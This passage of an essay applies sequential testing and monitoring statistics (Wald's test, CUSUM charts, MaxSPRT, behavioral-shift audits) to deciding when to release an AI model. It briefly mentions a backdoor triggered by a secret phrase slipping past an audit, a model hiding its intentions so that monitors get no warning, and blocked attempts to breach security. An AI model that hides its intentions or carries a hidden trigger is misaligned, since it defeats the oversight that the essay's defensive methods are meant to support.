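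Good was answering a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer. A bettor can calculate a horse's chance of winning from its jockey's name alone or from everything known about the race. Both calculations may be correct for the evidence they use, so Ayer asked why the bettor should prefer the second calculation. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces several earlier answers, including an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson and a proof in Leonard Savage's 1954 book on statistics.

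The theorem assumes that the decision-maker minimises expected loss, updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and loses almost nothing by gathering the evidence. It also assumes that gathering the evidence doesn't change the facts the decision depends on. This assumption can fail if the model learns from a test or if the delay gives an attacker time to steal the model. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) extends the theorem to evidence that is itself uncertain, such as a run that graders think was probably a failure.

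The theorem also relies on the developer's own beliefs about the test, which may be wrong. If the developer thinks the test catches 80% of dangerous models but it really catches 20%, they will expect a loss of 26.5 from testing for a week and releasing after a clean result. The true expected loss is 86.5, almost twice the loss from holding the model immediately.

### Working backwards

After the first week, the developer can release the model, hold it or test again, the same three choices as in Wald's test. QuantEcon describes Wald's approach as closely related to dynamic programming, which solves such problems by working backwards from the end. Kenneth Arrow, David Blackwell and Meyer Girshick worked out the Bayesian version in 1949.

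In the example, the current probability of danger, p, contains everything the developer needs to know about past results. As in the Kiefer-Weiss problem, the calculation starts from the last permitted week, when the developer can only release or hold. In every earlier week it can also test, at an expected loss of 2 plus the average of the losses already calculated for the following week. With no limit on the number of weeks, the smallest expected loss V satisfies

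V(p) = min{1,000p, 50(1 − p), 2 + P(clean) × V(p after clean) + P(failed) × V(p after failed)}.

The updates are easy to calculate using odds. A clean week multiplies the odds of danger by 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22, and a failed week multiplies them by 0.8/0.1, or 8. If the developer has to stop testing, it should release the model when p is below 4.8% and hold it otherwise. The table gives the expected future loss from each action.

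| Clean weeks so far | Probability of danger | Release now | Hold for good | Test again, then choose optimally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 100 | 45 | 9.1 |
| 1 | 2.4% | 24.1 | 48.8 | 6.6 |
| 2 | 0.55% | 5.5 | 49.7 | 3.9 |
| 3 | 0.12% | 1.2 | 49.9 | 2.7 |

The developer should release the model after three weeks if none of them fails. At that point, even perfect information could reduce the expected loss by only 1.2, which is less than the loss from waiting another week. If one week fails, the developer needs four clean weeks instead of three.

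After two clean weeks, the best decision depends on how many more tests the developer has time to run. If the third week fails, the probability of danger rises from 0.55% to 4.2%, which is still below the 4.8% threshold for release. A developer with time for only one more test would therefore release the model whatever the result, so running the test only raises the expected loss from 5.5 to 7.5. With time for two tests, the developer can respond to a failure in the third week by running the fourth, and the expected loss falls to 4.7. Continuing to test is then better than releasing, although an analysis that looked only one test ahead would favour release.

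A similar thing happens when the model fails its first week of tests. The probability of danger rises to 47%, and withholding the model permanently has an expected loss of about 26. One or two more weeks of tests can't improve on that, because even two clean results would leave the probability of danger only just low enough for release. Allowing three more weeks lowers the expected loss to 15, and removing the limit on testing lowers it to 9.8. A developer that compares only the next test with an immediate decision can give up on a good model too early.

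Time limits therefore raise the expected loss substantially here. Before any results are in, the best plan has an expected loss of 26.5 with at most one week of testing, 16.2 with two, 11.4 with four and 9.1 with no limit. The unlimited plan is to release the model once the probability of danger falls below about 0.34% and to hold it once the probability rises above about 91%. Like the SPRT, this plan has two fixed boundaries, but they are derived from the losses assigned to delay and wrong decisions rather than from chosen values of f and m.

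This assumes that once we know whether the model is dangerous, each week's result is independent of the other weeks' results. If each model would get the same result every week, 26.5 is the best the developer can achieve.

### When waiting becomes more expensive

The number of clean weeks required falls as each week becomes more expensive:

| Cost of one week | Clean weeks before release, if no week fails |
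|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 2 |
| 10 | 2 |
| 15 | 1 |
| more than 20.5 | no testing: hold at once |

The last row may look odd, since urgency normally favours release, but the table keeps the loss from permanently holding an acceptable model at 50. Keeping it fixed makes sense if the weekly cost is mostly experts' pay and computing time. If the weekly cost is mostly the benefit that customers forgo, the loss from a permanent hold should rise too. With both ten times higher, the best immediate decision would be to release the model, at an expected loss of 100, but testing for one week first would lower the expected loss to 85.

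A developer should therefore say which losses from delay it is counting. Lost revenue matters to the company, but some customers will buy a competitor's model instead, so the loss to society may be much smaller. If the new model fixes a safety flaw in the version already in use, the loss to society may be larger than the lost revenue.

### Release as an irreversible choice

In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied whether to build on wild land that nobody could later restore. They showed that someone who expects to learn more has a reason to wait, even without a dislike of risk, because they can still build later but cannot restore the land once they have built on it. Economists call the value of being able to use later information option value, or quasi-option value.

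In the example, a developer that must make a final choice today has an expected loss of 45. If it can keep the choice open and test, its expected loss is 9.1, including the loss that testing adds. The option to test is therefore worth about 36. The developer gives up that option if it releases or holds permanently, but developers can usually reconsider a hold.

Waiting is worth less if the developer can undo a release. Suppose it could withdraw a dangerous model quickly enough to limit the loss to 100. Immediate release would then have an expected loss of 10, and a week's test would lower that only to 8.5. If withdrawal limited the loss to 20, even perfect information would be worth only 2, the same as the loss from a week's delay. A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall downloaded weights or undo an attack that has already happened.

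Waiting is also worth little if the evidence can come only from real use. Suppose laboratory tests provide no evidence about a danger, but a week of release to 5% of customers would be as informative as the test in the example. If harm is proportional to the number of customers, a dangerous model would do 50 units of harm during that week. This adds 5 to the expected loss of 26.5 from a week's test, for a total of 31.5, compared with 45 for a permanent hold. The case for a limited release is much weaker if one malicious customer could cause the full loss.

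### Who pays for the evidence

So far, we have assumed that one decision-maker pays for the tests and suffers all the losses. In practice, the developer pays for most of the testing and earns the revenue, while other people bear much of the harm.

Emeric Henry and Marco Ottaviani modelled this split in 2019, with drug approval as their main application. One party pays for research to persuade another to approve a product. They compared ways of dividing control between the two parties with Wald's solution for a single decision-maker who counts the gains and losses of both. Giving authority to the party that does the research was best for society when research was expensive enough. That conclusion would apply to an AI model with a possible loss of 1,000 only if research were very expensive.

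*Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) studies a company that may abandon a valuable drug because trials cost too much. After each trial, the company updates its beliefs about the drug, then chooses the size of the next trial or quits. If an e-process reaches a fixed threshold, the regulator approves the drug and refunds part of the company's trial costs. The researchers find the company's best strategy by dynamic programming and use it to choose the refund. In simulations with data on antibiotics, their protocol increased the benefit to society by more than 35% compared with standard non-sequential protocols.

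The e-process would be just as useful at an AI gate, but the measure of social benefit would have to include the harm from a miss. In the drug-approval model, society gains the same amount from every approval, and only the approval threshold protects against an ineffective drug. The incentive problem also differs, since an AI developer is more likely to test too little before a profitable release than to abandon its AI model.

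Making developers pay for harm afterwards is another way to align their incentives. In a model by the economist Joshua Gans, this liability works better in many scenarios than restrictions imposed in advance. But a company can't pay for damage that far exceeds its assets, so liability is a weak deterrent against the worst outcomes.

### Slow adoption of a risky technology

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, ask how quickly an economy should adopt a technology such as generative AI. In their model, the new technology allows faster growth than the old one, but it may turn out to have very harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If a disaster happens, some of the industries that have adopted the technology will be unable to switch back. The damage is proportional to how good the technology has become, because a more capable system can do more harm.

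Society learns by waiting. If μ is the probability that a disaster is coming, and such a disaster would arrive at rate λ, then as long as nothing goes wrong μ falls at the rate

λμ(1 − μ).

An industry should adopt the technology once the immediate gain in output exceeds the expected loss from being unable to stop using it after a disaster. The industries with the smallest potential damage should therefore adopt it first. Adoption starts slowly and speeds up once society is fairly sure that no disaster is coming.

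Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with a 20% initial chance of disaster, an average wait of 20 years if there is one, and a 50% chance that an industry can't switch back. The damage is between one and five times an industry's output. After 20 years without a disaster, the probability that one is coming has fallen to 8.4%, and after 40 years to 3.3%. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year and almost 60 if it grows by 3.8%. (The old technology grows by 2%.)

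A technology that promises faster growth should be adopted more slowly if its potential damage is large. That damage also grows faster, and the benefits extend so far into the future that a short delay loses relatively little. If the damage is smaller than what the technology adds to output, faster growth is a reason to adopt it sooner.

These timescales are a poor guide to AI policy. The two technologies start out equally good, so an industry loses nothing at first by waiting. Under the paper's formula, no industry should adopt the slower-growing version for about 18 years or the faster-growing one for about nine. A developer whose new model is already much better than its old one loses more by waiting.

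A second important assumption is that society learns at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early use might teach people how to use it safely, or might increase the risk, and they advise caution about their conclusions. If most dangers appear only in use, the model's argument for waiting becomes an argument for small-scale experiments.

The paper's conclusion about companies is more robust. A company that bears only part of the damage from a technology adopts it too early, and the industries that can do the most harm to others may be among the first to adopt it. Taxes on use could correct this if regulators set them industry by industry. A simpler policy is to bar the most dangerous uses until the risk has fallen far enough and allow the others.

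### The argument that delay costs lives

Delay looks much worse if advanced AI would save lives. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) points out that about 170,000 people die every day, and argues that a superintelligent system could cure diseases and stop ageing. He compares launching one to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die.

The simplest version of the argument assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it. If a launch kills everyone with probability x, it increases life expectancy when

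(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any x below 97%. The threshold depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, it would fall to 33%.

This comparison allows only an immediate launch or none at all. In a second version, safety research reduces the risk over time, while people continue to die at a rate of 2.5% a year. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20% and research lowers it by a tenth each year. A year's wait then reduces the risk by about two percentage points. But 2.5% of people would die during that year, and 80% of them would have benefited from an immediate launch, so the cost is also about two points. The best wait is therefore short. The tables in the online forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* show how it varies:

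| Yearly reduction in risk | Wait from 5% risk | Wait from 20% risk | Wait from 50% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | none |
| 10% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 99% | 6 months | 10 months | 12 months |

Waiting helps little when research makes almost no progress, and a short wait is enough when progress is very fast. The longest waits are worthwhile when progress is moderate.

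With a 10% yearly reduction in risk, the model's optimal launch time comes while the chance of killing everyone is still 18.6%. Most people would probably reject launching at that risk, and the model's assumptions explain much of the result. The calculation counts only people who are alive now, so it treats extinction as no worse than the sum of their deaths. Bostrom notes that his earlier work, which counted future generations, found that very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely. In a reply under the LessWrong copy of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, someone who appears to be Bostrom declines to defend counting only existing people as the correct view.

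The result also changes if people care less about distant years of life. With a discount rate of 3% a year, the wait rises from eight months to 2.6 years if the risk starts at 20%. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year, the wait rises from nothing to 29 years. Medical progress without superintelligence could also lengthen the wait. Bostrom accepts that a foreseeable 90% drop in age-related decline might justify waiting 50 years, but this is a special case in the model.

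In another version, nobody knows the initial risk, and a series of safety tests provides evidence about it. Each test fails with a probability equal to the current risk. As in the weekly example, the best plan is a rule for responding to results. Testing can delay a launch or bring it forward. In one scenario, it raised the average wait from 3.9 to 5.1 years and lowered the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, where research progressed faster in later years, testing cut the average wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years but raised the average risk from 15.4% to 16.9%.

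Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, treats Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. The description fits the part about development, because many of Bostrom's scenarios favour building the system sooner. But they also often favour pausing for months or a few years before releasing it. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, likewise summarises Bostrom in his newsletter *Import AI 445* as allowing for a pause near the very end while warning that pauses are risky.

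The pause before release matters most for a developer at a gate. Bostrom assumes that safety research speeds up once researchers can study the finished system, so that the risk falls at 70% a year for the first few months and 25% a year for the following year. Those rates are guesses, but it is plausible that research speeds up at that point. For example, after the incidents with its long-horizon model, OpenAI could write tests based on what the model had done, which would have been difficult before the model existed.

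### What a pause has to achieve

Other proposals would slow the whole industry. Acemoglu and Lensman note that some experts want a slower rollout partly because it would give researchers time to find the dangers and governments time to write rules. The value of a slowdown depends on how much of this work people would do in the extra time. OpenAI's decision to delay its largest training run until it had more evidence of alignment fits the rule well, because the company tied the delay to information that could change its decision.

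Bostrom lists many ways a badly planned pause could do harm. Development might move to less careful companies or into secret military programmes. Computing hardware could keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances very suddenly afterwards. A pause that comes too early might also convince people that pauses are pointless. Some of these effects would make the delay itself more harmful, while others would make the eventual release more dangerous. A developer holding one model for a few weeks risks much less of this than a government halting an industry for years.

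Governments can also prepare before deciding whether to slow anything down. *Radical Optionality* argues that they should build the capacity to govern advanced AI now, because early rules may lock in poor designs and late ones may no longer work. Trained evaluators and access to models would make each later week of testing more informative. In the weekly example, a test that caught 95% of dangerous models instead of 80% would lower the expected loss after one week from 26.5 to 11.5.

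## Releasing in stages and watching for change

Some evidence about a model only appears once people use it, as OpenAI found with its long-horizon model. Customers give a model tasks that last for days, connect it to software that evaluators didn't anticipate, and sometimes attack it for profit. A limited release can therefore serve as a further test, with real use providing the trials.

The users bear the risk of this test. If 1,000 customers each use a model ten times a day and it fails 5% of the time, it fails 500 times a day until somebody notices. The first users may also differ from later ones, since staff and selected companies have little reason to attack the model. A use counts as a trial only if a person or an automated grader checks the result.

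### How little a clean stage says about a larger one

Suppose a model has had n uses without a failure, and that beforehand the developer considered every failure rate p from 0 to 100% equally likely. The probability that the next k uses are also clean is

∫(1 − p)^(n+k) dp / ∫(1 − p)^n dp = (n + 1)/(n + k + 1).

After 1,000 clean uses, this gives:

| Further uses | Chance that all are clean |
|---|---|
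| 52 | 95% |
| 100 | 91% |
| 1,000 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 9% |
| 100,000 | 1% |

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) derived the same rule for operating time in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. If a system has run for t₀ hours without failing, an observer with no prior knowledge should give it a t₀/(t₀ + t) chance of surviving another t hours. Civil aircraft had to have fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours. For the observer to give a system even a 50% chance of running a billion hours without failure, it would first have to run for a billion hours in testing without failing.

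Prior evidence can raise these figures. The simplest version of their formula treats it as additional clean operation. If earlier tests and experience with similar models count as 9,000 clean uses, the chance of 10,000 more clean uses after the first 1,000 rises from 9% to 50%. But the developer has to justify the 9,000, and Littlewood and Strigini doubted that software developers usually could. An observer who claims a median of a million hours to failure after 1,000 hours of testing must essentially have believed that figure before the testing began.

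A good track record helps less than one might expect. If a development method has produced n successful products in a row and nothing else is known about it, the chance that the next one succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After twelve safe models, the thirteenth still has a 7% chance of being unsafe.

Fixing failures as they appear also brings diminishing returns, because the most frequent faults tend to show up first. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, but the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so evidence from the old model's failure-free operation doesn't automatically apply to a model retrained after a failure. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*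 (2026) describes methods for carrying over some of that evidence, including ones that assume the change was an improvement.

### How fast exposure may grow

Releasing a model in smaller steps lets the developer stop after the first failure, but it doesn't make the model any less likely to fail. The next table compares three ways of going from 1,000 clean uses to a total of 11,000, again starting from no prior knowledge. In each, the developer stops at the end of the first stage that contains a failure.

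| Growth in total use | Stages | Chance of at least one failure | Average number of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 1 | 91% | 10 |
| At most doubling per stage | 4 | 91% | 1.8 |
| About 5% per stage | 47 | 91% | just under 1 |

Doubling provides most of the benefit in four stages. The slowest plan keeps the chance of a failure in any one stage at 5%, but it would take almost a year with weekly stages.

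A developer with good prior evidence can move through the stages faster. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, worked out how much faster for self-driving vehicles. Their method needs only one number from the assessor, the prior probability that the system will never cause a mishap. For the remaining probability, they assume whichever failure rates make the prediction of future safety most pessimistic.

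For example, suppose the assessor is 92% confident that a system never fails, and it has completed 1,000 uses without a failure. The worst case for the next stage of 5,000 uses is a system that fails about once in 2,700. Such a system would have a 69% chance of getting through the first 1,000 uses, but only a 16% chance of getting through 5,000 more. Even then, the overall chance of a failure in the next stage is just under 5%.

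| Next stage, as a multiple of past clean use | Prior confidence needed for a 95% chance of no mishap |
|---|---|
| 0.04 | 7.1% |
| 0.2 | 50% |
| 1 | 82% |
| 5 | 92% |
| 100 | 95% |

For a stage 100 times as large as all past use, the assessor needs almost as much confidence before seeing the clean record as after, so the record adds almost nothing.

These multiples limit how fast use can grow. The reaction period is the time the developer needs to notice a failure and withdraw the model. If the permitted multiple is k and past clean use is n, at most kn further uses may take place during one reaction period, so total use may grow by a factor of at most 1 + k per period. With a reaction period of one week and a 5% risk per period, a tenfold increase takes about 45 weeks with no prior knowledge and about nine days with 92% prior confidence.

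In one of Bishop and colleagues' examples, five vehicles run for two years without a mishap. With k at 5, this record supports another ten years of operation with the same five vehicles. If ten new vehicles join the fleet every month, that period falls to ten months. Adding only three a month for the first year extends it to 15.4 months.

Hardly anyone could claim that a large AI model never fails. For complex systems, Bishop and colleagues suggest claiming instead a failure rate so low that it makes no difference over the period considered, though this only works for short periods. Even this claim needs care, because a 10% doubt can dominate a safety claim, as Strigini (2025) points out in workshop slides. If a system has a 90% chance of a mishap rate of one in ten million and a 10% chance of a rate of one in a hundred, the average risk is about one in a thousand.

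The method also assumes that uses are independent and that neither the system nor its environment changes. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that if tests may be correlated, a growing number of clean results can eventually reduce confidence in a low failure rate, unless the system might be entirely free of faults. This can happen because a very long clean record can be a sign that the tests keep repeating one another.

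A single mishap also erases all the confidence built up with this method. That is appropriate for severe failures, where none is acceptable. But in the running example (1% acceptable, 5% dangerous), even a good model will fail within the first few hundred uses, so the developer needs a method that tolerates some failures.

### The CUSUM chart

The British statistician E. S. Page published such a method in 1954, the cumulative sum or CUSUM chart. As in Wald's test, each failure adds 1.609 to a score and each clean trial subtracts 0.041, but the score never falls below zero:

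new score = max(0, old score + log likelihood ratio of the trial).

The developer raises an alarm when the score reaches a set threshold. The test has no lower boundary for release, because the model is already in use.

The reset at zero stops a good record from hiding a later change. An acceptable model's score falls by 0.0247 per trial on average, so without the reset it would be about −247 after 10,000 trials. If the model then became dangerous, its score would rise by only 0.0413 per trial and take about 6,000 trials to return to zero.

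At a height of 4, two failures are never enough for an alarm. Three failures within 23 trials are enough, as are four within 63 or five within 103. Treating the score as a chain of states and solving for the average time to an alarm gives these figures:

| Height | Average trials to an alarm at a 5% failure rate | Average trials to a false alarm at a 1% failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63 | 1,130 |
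| 4 | 87 | 3,450 |
| 5 | 113 | 10,400 |

Raising the threshold by one unit delays detection by about 25 trials but makes false alarms about a third as frequent. A higher threshold therefore adds little delay for the false alarms it prevents, and a busy service needs one. If a developer checks 1,000 uses a day, a threshold of 4 leads to a false alarm every three or four days. Reducing that to about one a year requires a threshold between 8 and 9, and detection then takes about 200 trials, or five hours.

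Detection also depends on how many uses the developer checks. If it checks only 1% of them at random, the 87 trials at a height of 4 correspond to 8,700 uses, and a model with a 5% failure rate will have failed 435 times before the alarm.

The chart works best for the failure rate it was designed to detect. If the rate rises from 1% to 2% instead of 5%, a chart with its alarm at height 4 takes about 520 trials on average to signal. Medical researchers had a similar problem when they began to monitor vaccines.

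### Vaccine surveillance and the maximized SPRT

Trials before approval are too small to reveal very rare side effects. Rotashield, a vaccine against rotavirus, reached American infants in late 1998. By July 1999 there were reports of intussusception, a dangerous folding of the bowel. The risk 3 to 14 days after vaccination was more than 20 times the risk in unvaccinated infants. Over 500,000 infants had received at least one dose before the manufacturer withdrew the vaccine, according to *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* (Davis, 2013).

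The Vaccine Safety Datalink, a collaboration between the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and several health insurers, responded by building a system that checks medical records every week. It covers more than nine million people at a time. The researchers first used Wald's test, which required them to choose in advance how large an increase in risk to look for. They found that different choices of this size could lead to opposite conclusions about the same vaccine.

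Suppose researchers monitoring a vaccine expect 100 cases of an illness and observe 120. This result is 6.5 times as probable if the vaccine raises the risk by 20% as if it has no effect, but about 20 million times as probable if it has no effect as if it doubles the risk. Researchers who looked only for a doubling would conclude that the vaccine was safe.

Martin Kulldorff solved this with the maximized SPRT, or MaxSPRT, which uses the increase that fits the data best. If c is the observed number of cases and e the expected number, the log likelihood ratio for a simple count is

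c × ln(c/e) − (c − e)

when c is above e, and zero otherwise. Choosing the best fit after seeing the data makes a false alarm more likely, so the signal threshold has to be higher. As *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* explains, researchers calculate it in advance from the permitted error, the number of looks and the expected amount of data at each look. That error is f, and the threshold alone doesn't limit m.

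Weekly monitoring found that a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox doubled the risk of seizures compared with giving the chickenpox vaccine separately (relative risk 1.98, 95% confidence interval 1.43 to 2.73). Health authorities then changed their recommendation for the first dose. Doctors also reported Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, after a new meningitis vaccine, but the Datalink found no increase in the disorder and vaccination continued.

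Monitoring can also mislead when detection improves over time. In an early trial of the system, a newer whooping cough vaccine appeared to cause more seizures than the old one, probably because the insurers had become better at recording them. The result reversed once Davis and his colleagues corrected for the trend. An AI developer that improves its monitoring could likewise mistake better detection for a worse model.

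In *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance*, Gandhi, Iannacone and colleagues (2025), who work for the vaccine manufacturer Pfizer, reviewed 18 vaccine studies of this kind, 11 of which used a form of MaxSPRT. They cite an early signal that the shingles vaccine Shingrix increased the risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome fivefold, but the signal did not last. They warn that these studies can miss small increases in rare illnesses. Some studies in the Datalink wait 12 weeks for records to become complete. *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* notes that the usual calculations assume old data will not change, but late or corrected records do change it.

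MaxSPRT suits a new product whose risk is steady from the start. CUSUM is better for a model that behaves well for months and then changes, because MaxSPRT averages the new failures with the whole earlier record.

### Comparing a model with its earlier version

A developer or regulator can also look for changes by comparing how the approved and current versions answer the same prompts. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test that needs only the ability to send prompts and read the answers.

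A scoring program rates each answer from 0 to 1, for example for toxicity, and a small neural network learns to tell the two versions apart by their scores. After each batch, the test places a bet based on what the network learned from earlier batches. The stake is an e-process against the hypothesis that behaviour hasn't changed by more than a permitted amount. The test reports a change when the stake reaches 20, which limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%.

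The researchers fine-tuned three open models to remove their safety training and saved ten altered versions of each. For Llama 3 8B, the test detected even the versions closest to the original almost 80% of the time within 2,000 prompts, and it needed fewer prompts for larger changes. When they compared each original model with itself, the false alarm rate stayed below 5% over 4,000 prompts.

One version of Llama 3, trained on describing code, detecting stereotypes and altering sentences, became more toxic than a version someone had deliberately "uncensored", even though those tasks had nothing to do with safety. Developers should therefore repeat safety tests even after training that seems harmless.

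In a separate experiment on translation, the test usually took only about 100 prompts to distinguish Llama 3 from a model that translates much better. The test allowed as much change as adding examples to the prompt would make. If a developer allows some change, it should keep comparing new versions with the original approved model to avoid bio-creep.

Richter and colleagues acknowledge that their test can miss isolated changes, such as a backdoor that only a secret phrase activates. It also needs a reliable scoring program, which doesn't yet exist for behaviours such as deception. Because both versions receive the same prompts, the test can't detect a rise in failures caused by a change in what users ask for. The developer needs a CUSUM chart of real use to detect that.

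### When the alarm comes too late

All these methods depend on somebody noticing the failures. If users report only one in five, a model with a 5% failure rate looks like one with a 1% rate. With an alarm height of 4, the average time to an alarm rises from 87 uses to 3,450. Vaccine researchers moved to medical records partly because voluntary reports are incomplete and don't show how many people received the vaccine. An AI developer can similarly check a random sample of uses instead of waiting for complaints.

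Some harms also take time to appear. If a developer doubles total use every week and a harm takes 12 weeks to come to light, total use will be 4,096 times as large by then. The reaction period that limits growth must therefore include the delay before anyone learns of the harm.

People who want to misuse a model can adapt to the release plan. They may share a successful attack online or save it until the model is widely available. If they do, a limited release without incidents is weak evidence about what will happen afterwards, however many uses it included.

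Rare catastrophes are even harder to detect. A failure that happens once in a million uses has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a limited release of 100,000 uses. After general release, at ten million uses a day, it would happen about ten times a day. If even one such failure is intolerable, waiting for an alarm is not enough, because the alarm comes only after the failure has happened.

Developers can partly make up for the rarity of catastrophes by looking for warning signs, such as blocked attempts to get past a security barrier. If a catastrophe happens once per million uses and there are 100 blocked attempts for each one, 100,000 uses should produce about ten blocked attempts. The ratio is hard to know in advance, though, and a model that hides its intentions may give no warning.

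### What a developer can still undo

An alarm is only useful if the developer can act on it. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can usually cut off access or return users to an earlier version, which is called rollback. Rollback works best if the developer has kept the old version running and rehearsed the switch. Even then it takes time. In OpenAI's September incident, the training run continued for about two and a half hours after monitoring flagged it. A public service with 10,000 uses an hour would have another 25,000 uses in that time.

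Rollback stops further use of the new version but can't reverse earlier uses or retrieve stolen data and dangerous instructions that someone has already saved. It may also bring back flaws that the new version had fixed, or interrupt services that customers rely on.

A developer can't roll back a model once it has published the weights. It can offer the model on its own servers first, but this hosted stage provides only limited evidence about what will happen after publication, because people who have the weights can remove safeguards and retrain the model where the developer can't see them. The decision to publish therefore needs a much stricter gate than a decision to add more customers.

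The value of staged release therefore depends heavily on the type of harm:

| Harm | Would a small stage reveal it? | Could the developer limit it after an alarm? |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent minor errors, such as misfiling documents | Yes, with a few hundred checked uses | Yes |
| Harm that appears late, such as the effects of poor medical advice | Only if someone follows up the users | Partly |
| Attacks by people who wait for general release | Usually not | Partly, by blocking users or withdrawing the model |
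| A very rare catastrophe | Almost never, unless there are warning signs | No |
| Misuse of published weights | Only in part, during a hosted stage | No |

Staged release is a good safeguard against the first kind of harm and a useful one against the second if growth is slow enough. For the other three, the developer needs strong evidence before the first user gets access, or before it publishes the weights.

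## Judging a reported result when the stopping rule is unclear

A regulator may read that a model failed four of 229 trials without learning why testing stopped there. The developer may have planned 229 trials, run out of time, or stopped once the result was good enough. Statisticians have disagreed since the 1940s about whether the reason for stopping should affect how the result is interpreted.

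### One result, two p-values

In *The Likelihood Principle*, Berger and Wolpert (1988) discuss an example in which a tester records nine successes and three failures and wants to know whether the chance of success is greater than one half. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this good if the chance of success is one half.

If the tester planned twelve trials, a result at least this good means nine or more successes, which has a probability of 299/4,096, or 7.3%. If the tester planned to stop at the third failure, a result at least this good means nine or more successes before that failure. This happens when the first eleven trials contain at most two failures, which has a probability of 67/2,048, or 3.3%. The result is therefore significant at the 5% level under the second plan but not the first.

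The likelihoods tell the two plans apart much less. If s is the chance of success, the probability of the result is

twelve trials planned: 220 × s⁹(1 − s)³

stop at the third failure: 55 × s⁹(1 − s)³.

The numbers 220 and 55 count the possible orders of the results. There are fewer under the second plan because the last trial has to be a failure. The first expression is four times the second for every value of s, so the likelihood ratio between any two values of s is the same under both plans.

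According to the likelihood principle, results with proportional likelihoods provide the same evidence about the unknown quantity. *Statistical Inference Lecture Two* (Shaw, 2019) derives from this principle that the stopping rule is irrelevant in general. A rule that depends only on the results so far multiplies the probability of the data by a factor that doesn't contain the unknown rate, so the factor cancels out of every likelihood ratio.

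In the running example (1% acceptable, 5% dangerous), suppose a model fails four times in 229 trials. The p-value for a 5% failure rate varies almost ninefold with the plan:

| Why testing stopped | p-value |
|---|---|
| The tester planned to stop at the fourth failure | 0.31% |
| The tester planned 229 trials | 0.97% |
| The tester checked after every trial and stopped once the results would pass a single-look test with an m of 1% | 2.7% |

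In all three cases, the result is 17 times as probable from an acceptable model as from a dangerous one.

### The case for ignoring the stopping rule

George Barnard argued in 1947 that the stopping rule is irrelevant, and he explained the idea to Leonard Savage in 1952. *Barnard's Birthday* (2013) reproduces a later exchange between them, published in 1962. In it, Savage recalled that he had first thought the idea a scandal but by then could scarcely believe that some people resisted "an idea so patently right".

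Barnard originally argued that a stopping rule is the experimenter's intention, which the people judging the experiment can't see. Savage said he had never been comfortable with this argument. It is also weak at an AI gate, because a developer can write the plan down and give it to an auditor before testing starts.

Allan Birnbaum gave a better argument in 1962. Suppose a fair coin flip decides whether the tester will run twelve trials or stop at the third failure, and the result is again nine successes and three failures. Given this result, the probability that the tester used the twelve-trial plan is 220/(220 + 55), or 80%, whatever the value of s. Learning which plan the tester used therefore adds no information about s. Anyone who also accepts that only the experiment performed matters, and not the alternative, has to accept the likelihood principle.

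Berger and Wolpert also give an argument from estimation. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two plans is used, and from the same results a statistician would estimate a failure rate of 2% under one plan and 4% under the other. Estimating 3% in both cases gives a smaller average squared error, whatever the true rate is, so letting the stopping rule affect the estimate only adds noise.

Their practical argument is that experiments end for all sorts of reasons, such as the experimenter having a dinner date. If an experimenter forgets to record the stopping rule and then dies, it seems odd that others must guess the rule before they can analyse the data.

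These arguments are strong if the reader wants to know about one model. They don't help a developer that has promised to release at most 1% of dangerous models, because whether it keeps that promise depends on its testing plan. Birnbaum himself later came close to rejecting the likelihood principle, partly out of concern about controlling errors.

Berger and Wolpert also limit the principle to cases where, once the data are known, the reason for stopping doesn't depend on the unknown failure rate. If a developer ends an AI test early because staff using the model internally have seen it misbehave, the decision to stop is evidence about the failure rate that the published counts leave out.

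### Sampling to a foregone conclusion

The main objection to ignoring the stopping rule is that a tester who can stop at any time can guarantee a misleading result. Berger and Wolpert credit Peter Armitage with publishing the first discussion of this problem, in 1961. Armitage agreed that likelihood ratios don't depend on the stopping rule, but he saw this as a reason not to rely on them.

The philosopher Deborah Mayo gives an example in *U-Phil blogging the likelihood principle new summary* (2012). A tester measures a quantity whose true mean is zero and continues until the sample mean is 1.96 standard errors from zero, the usual 5% threshold, which is certain to happen eventually. If it happens after 169 measurements, the sample mean is 0.15 standard deviations from zero. Under the likelihood principle, this is the same evidence as an identical result from a study that had planned 169 measurements.

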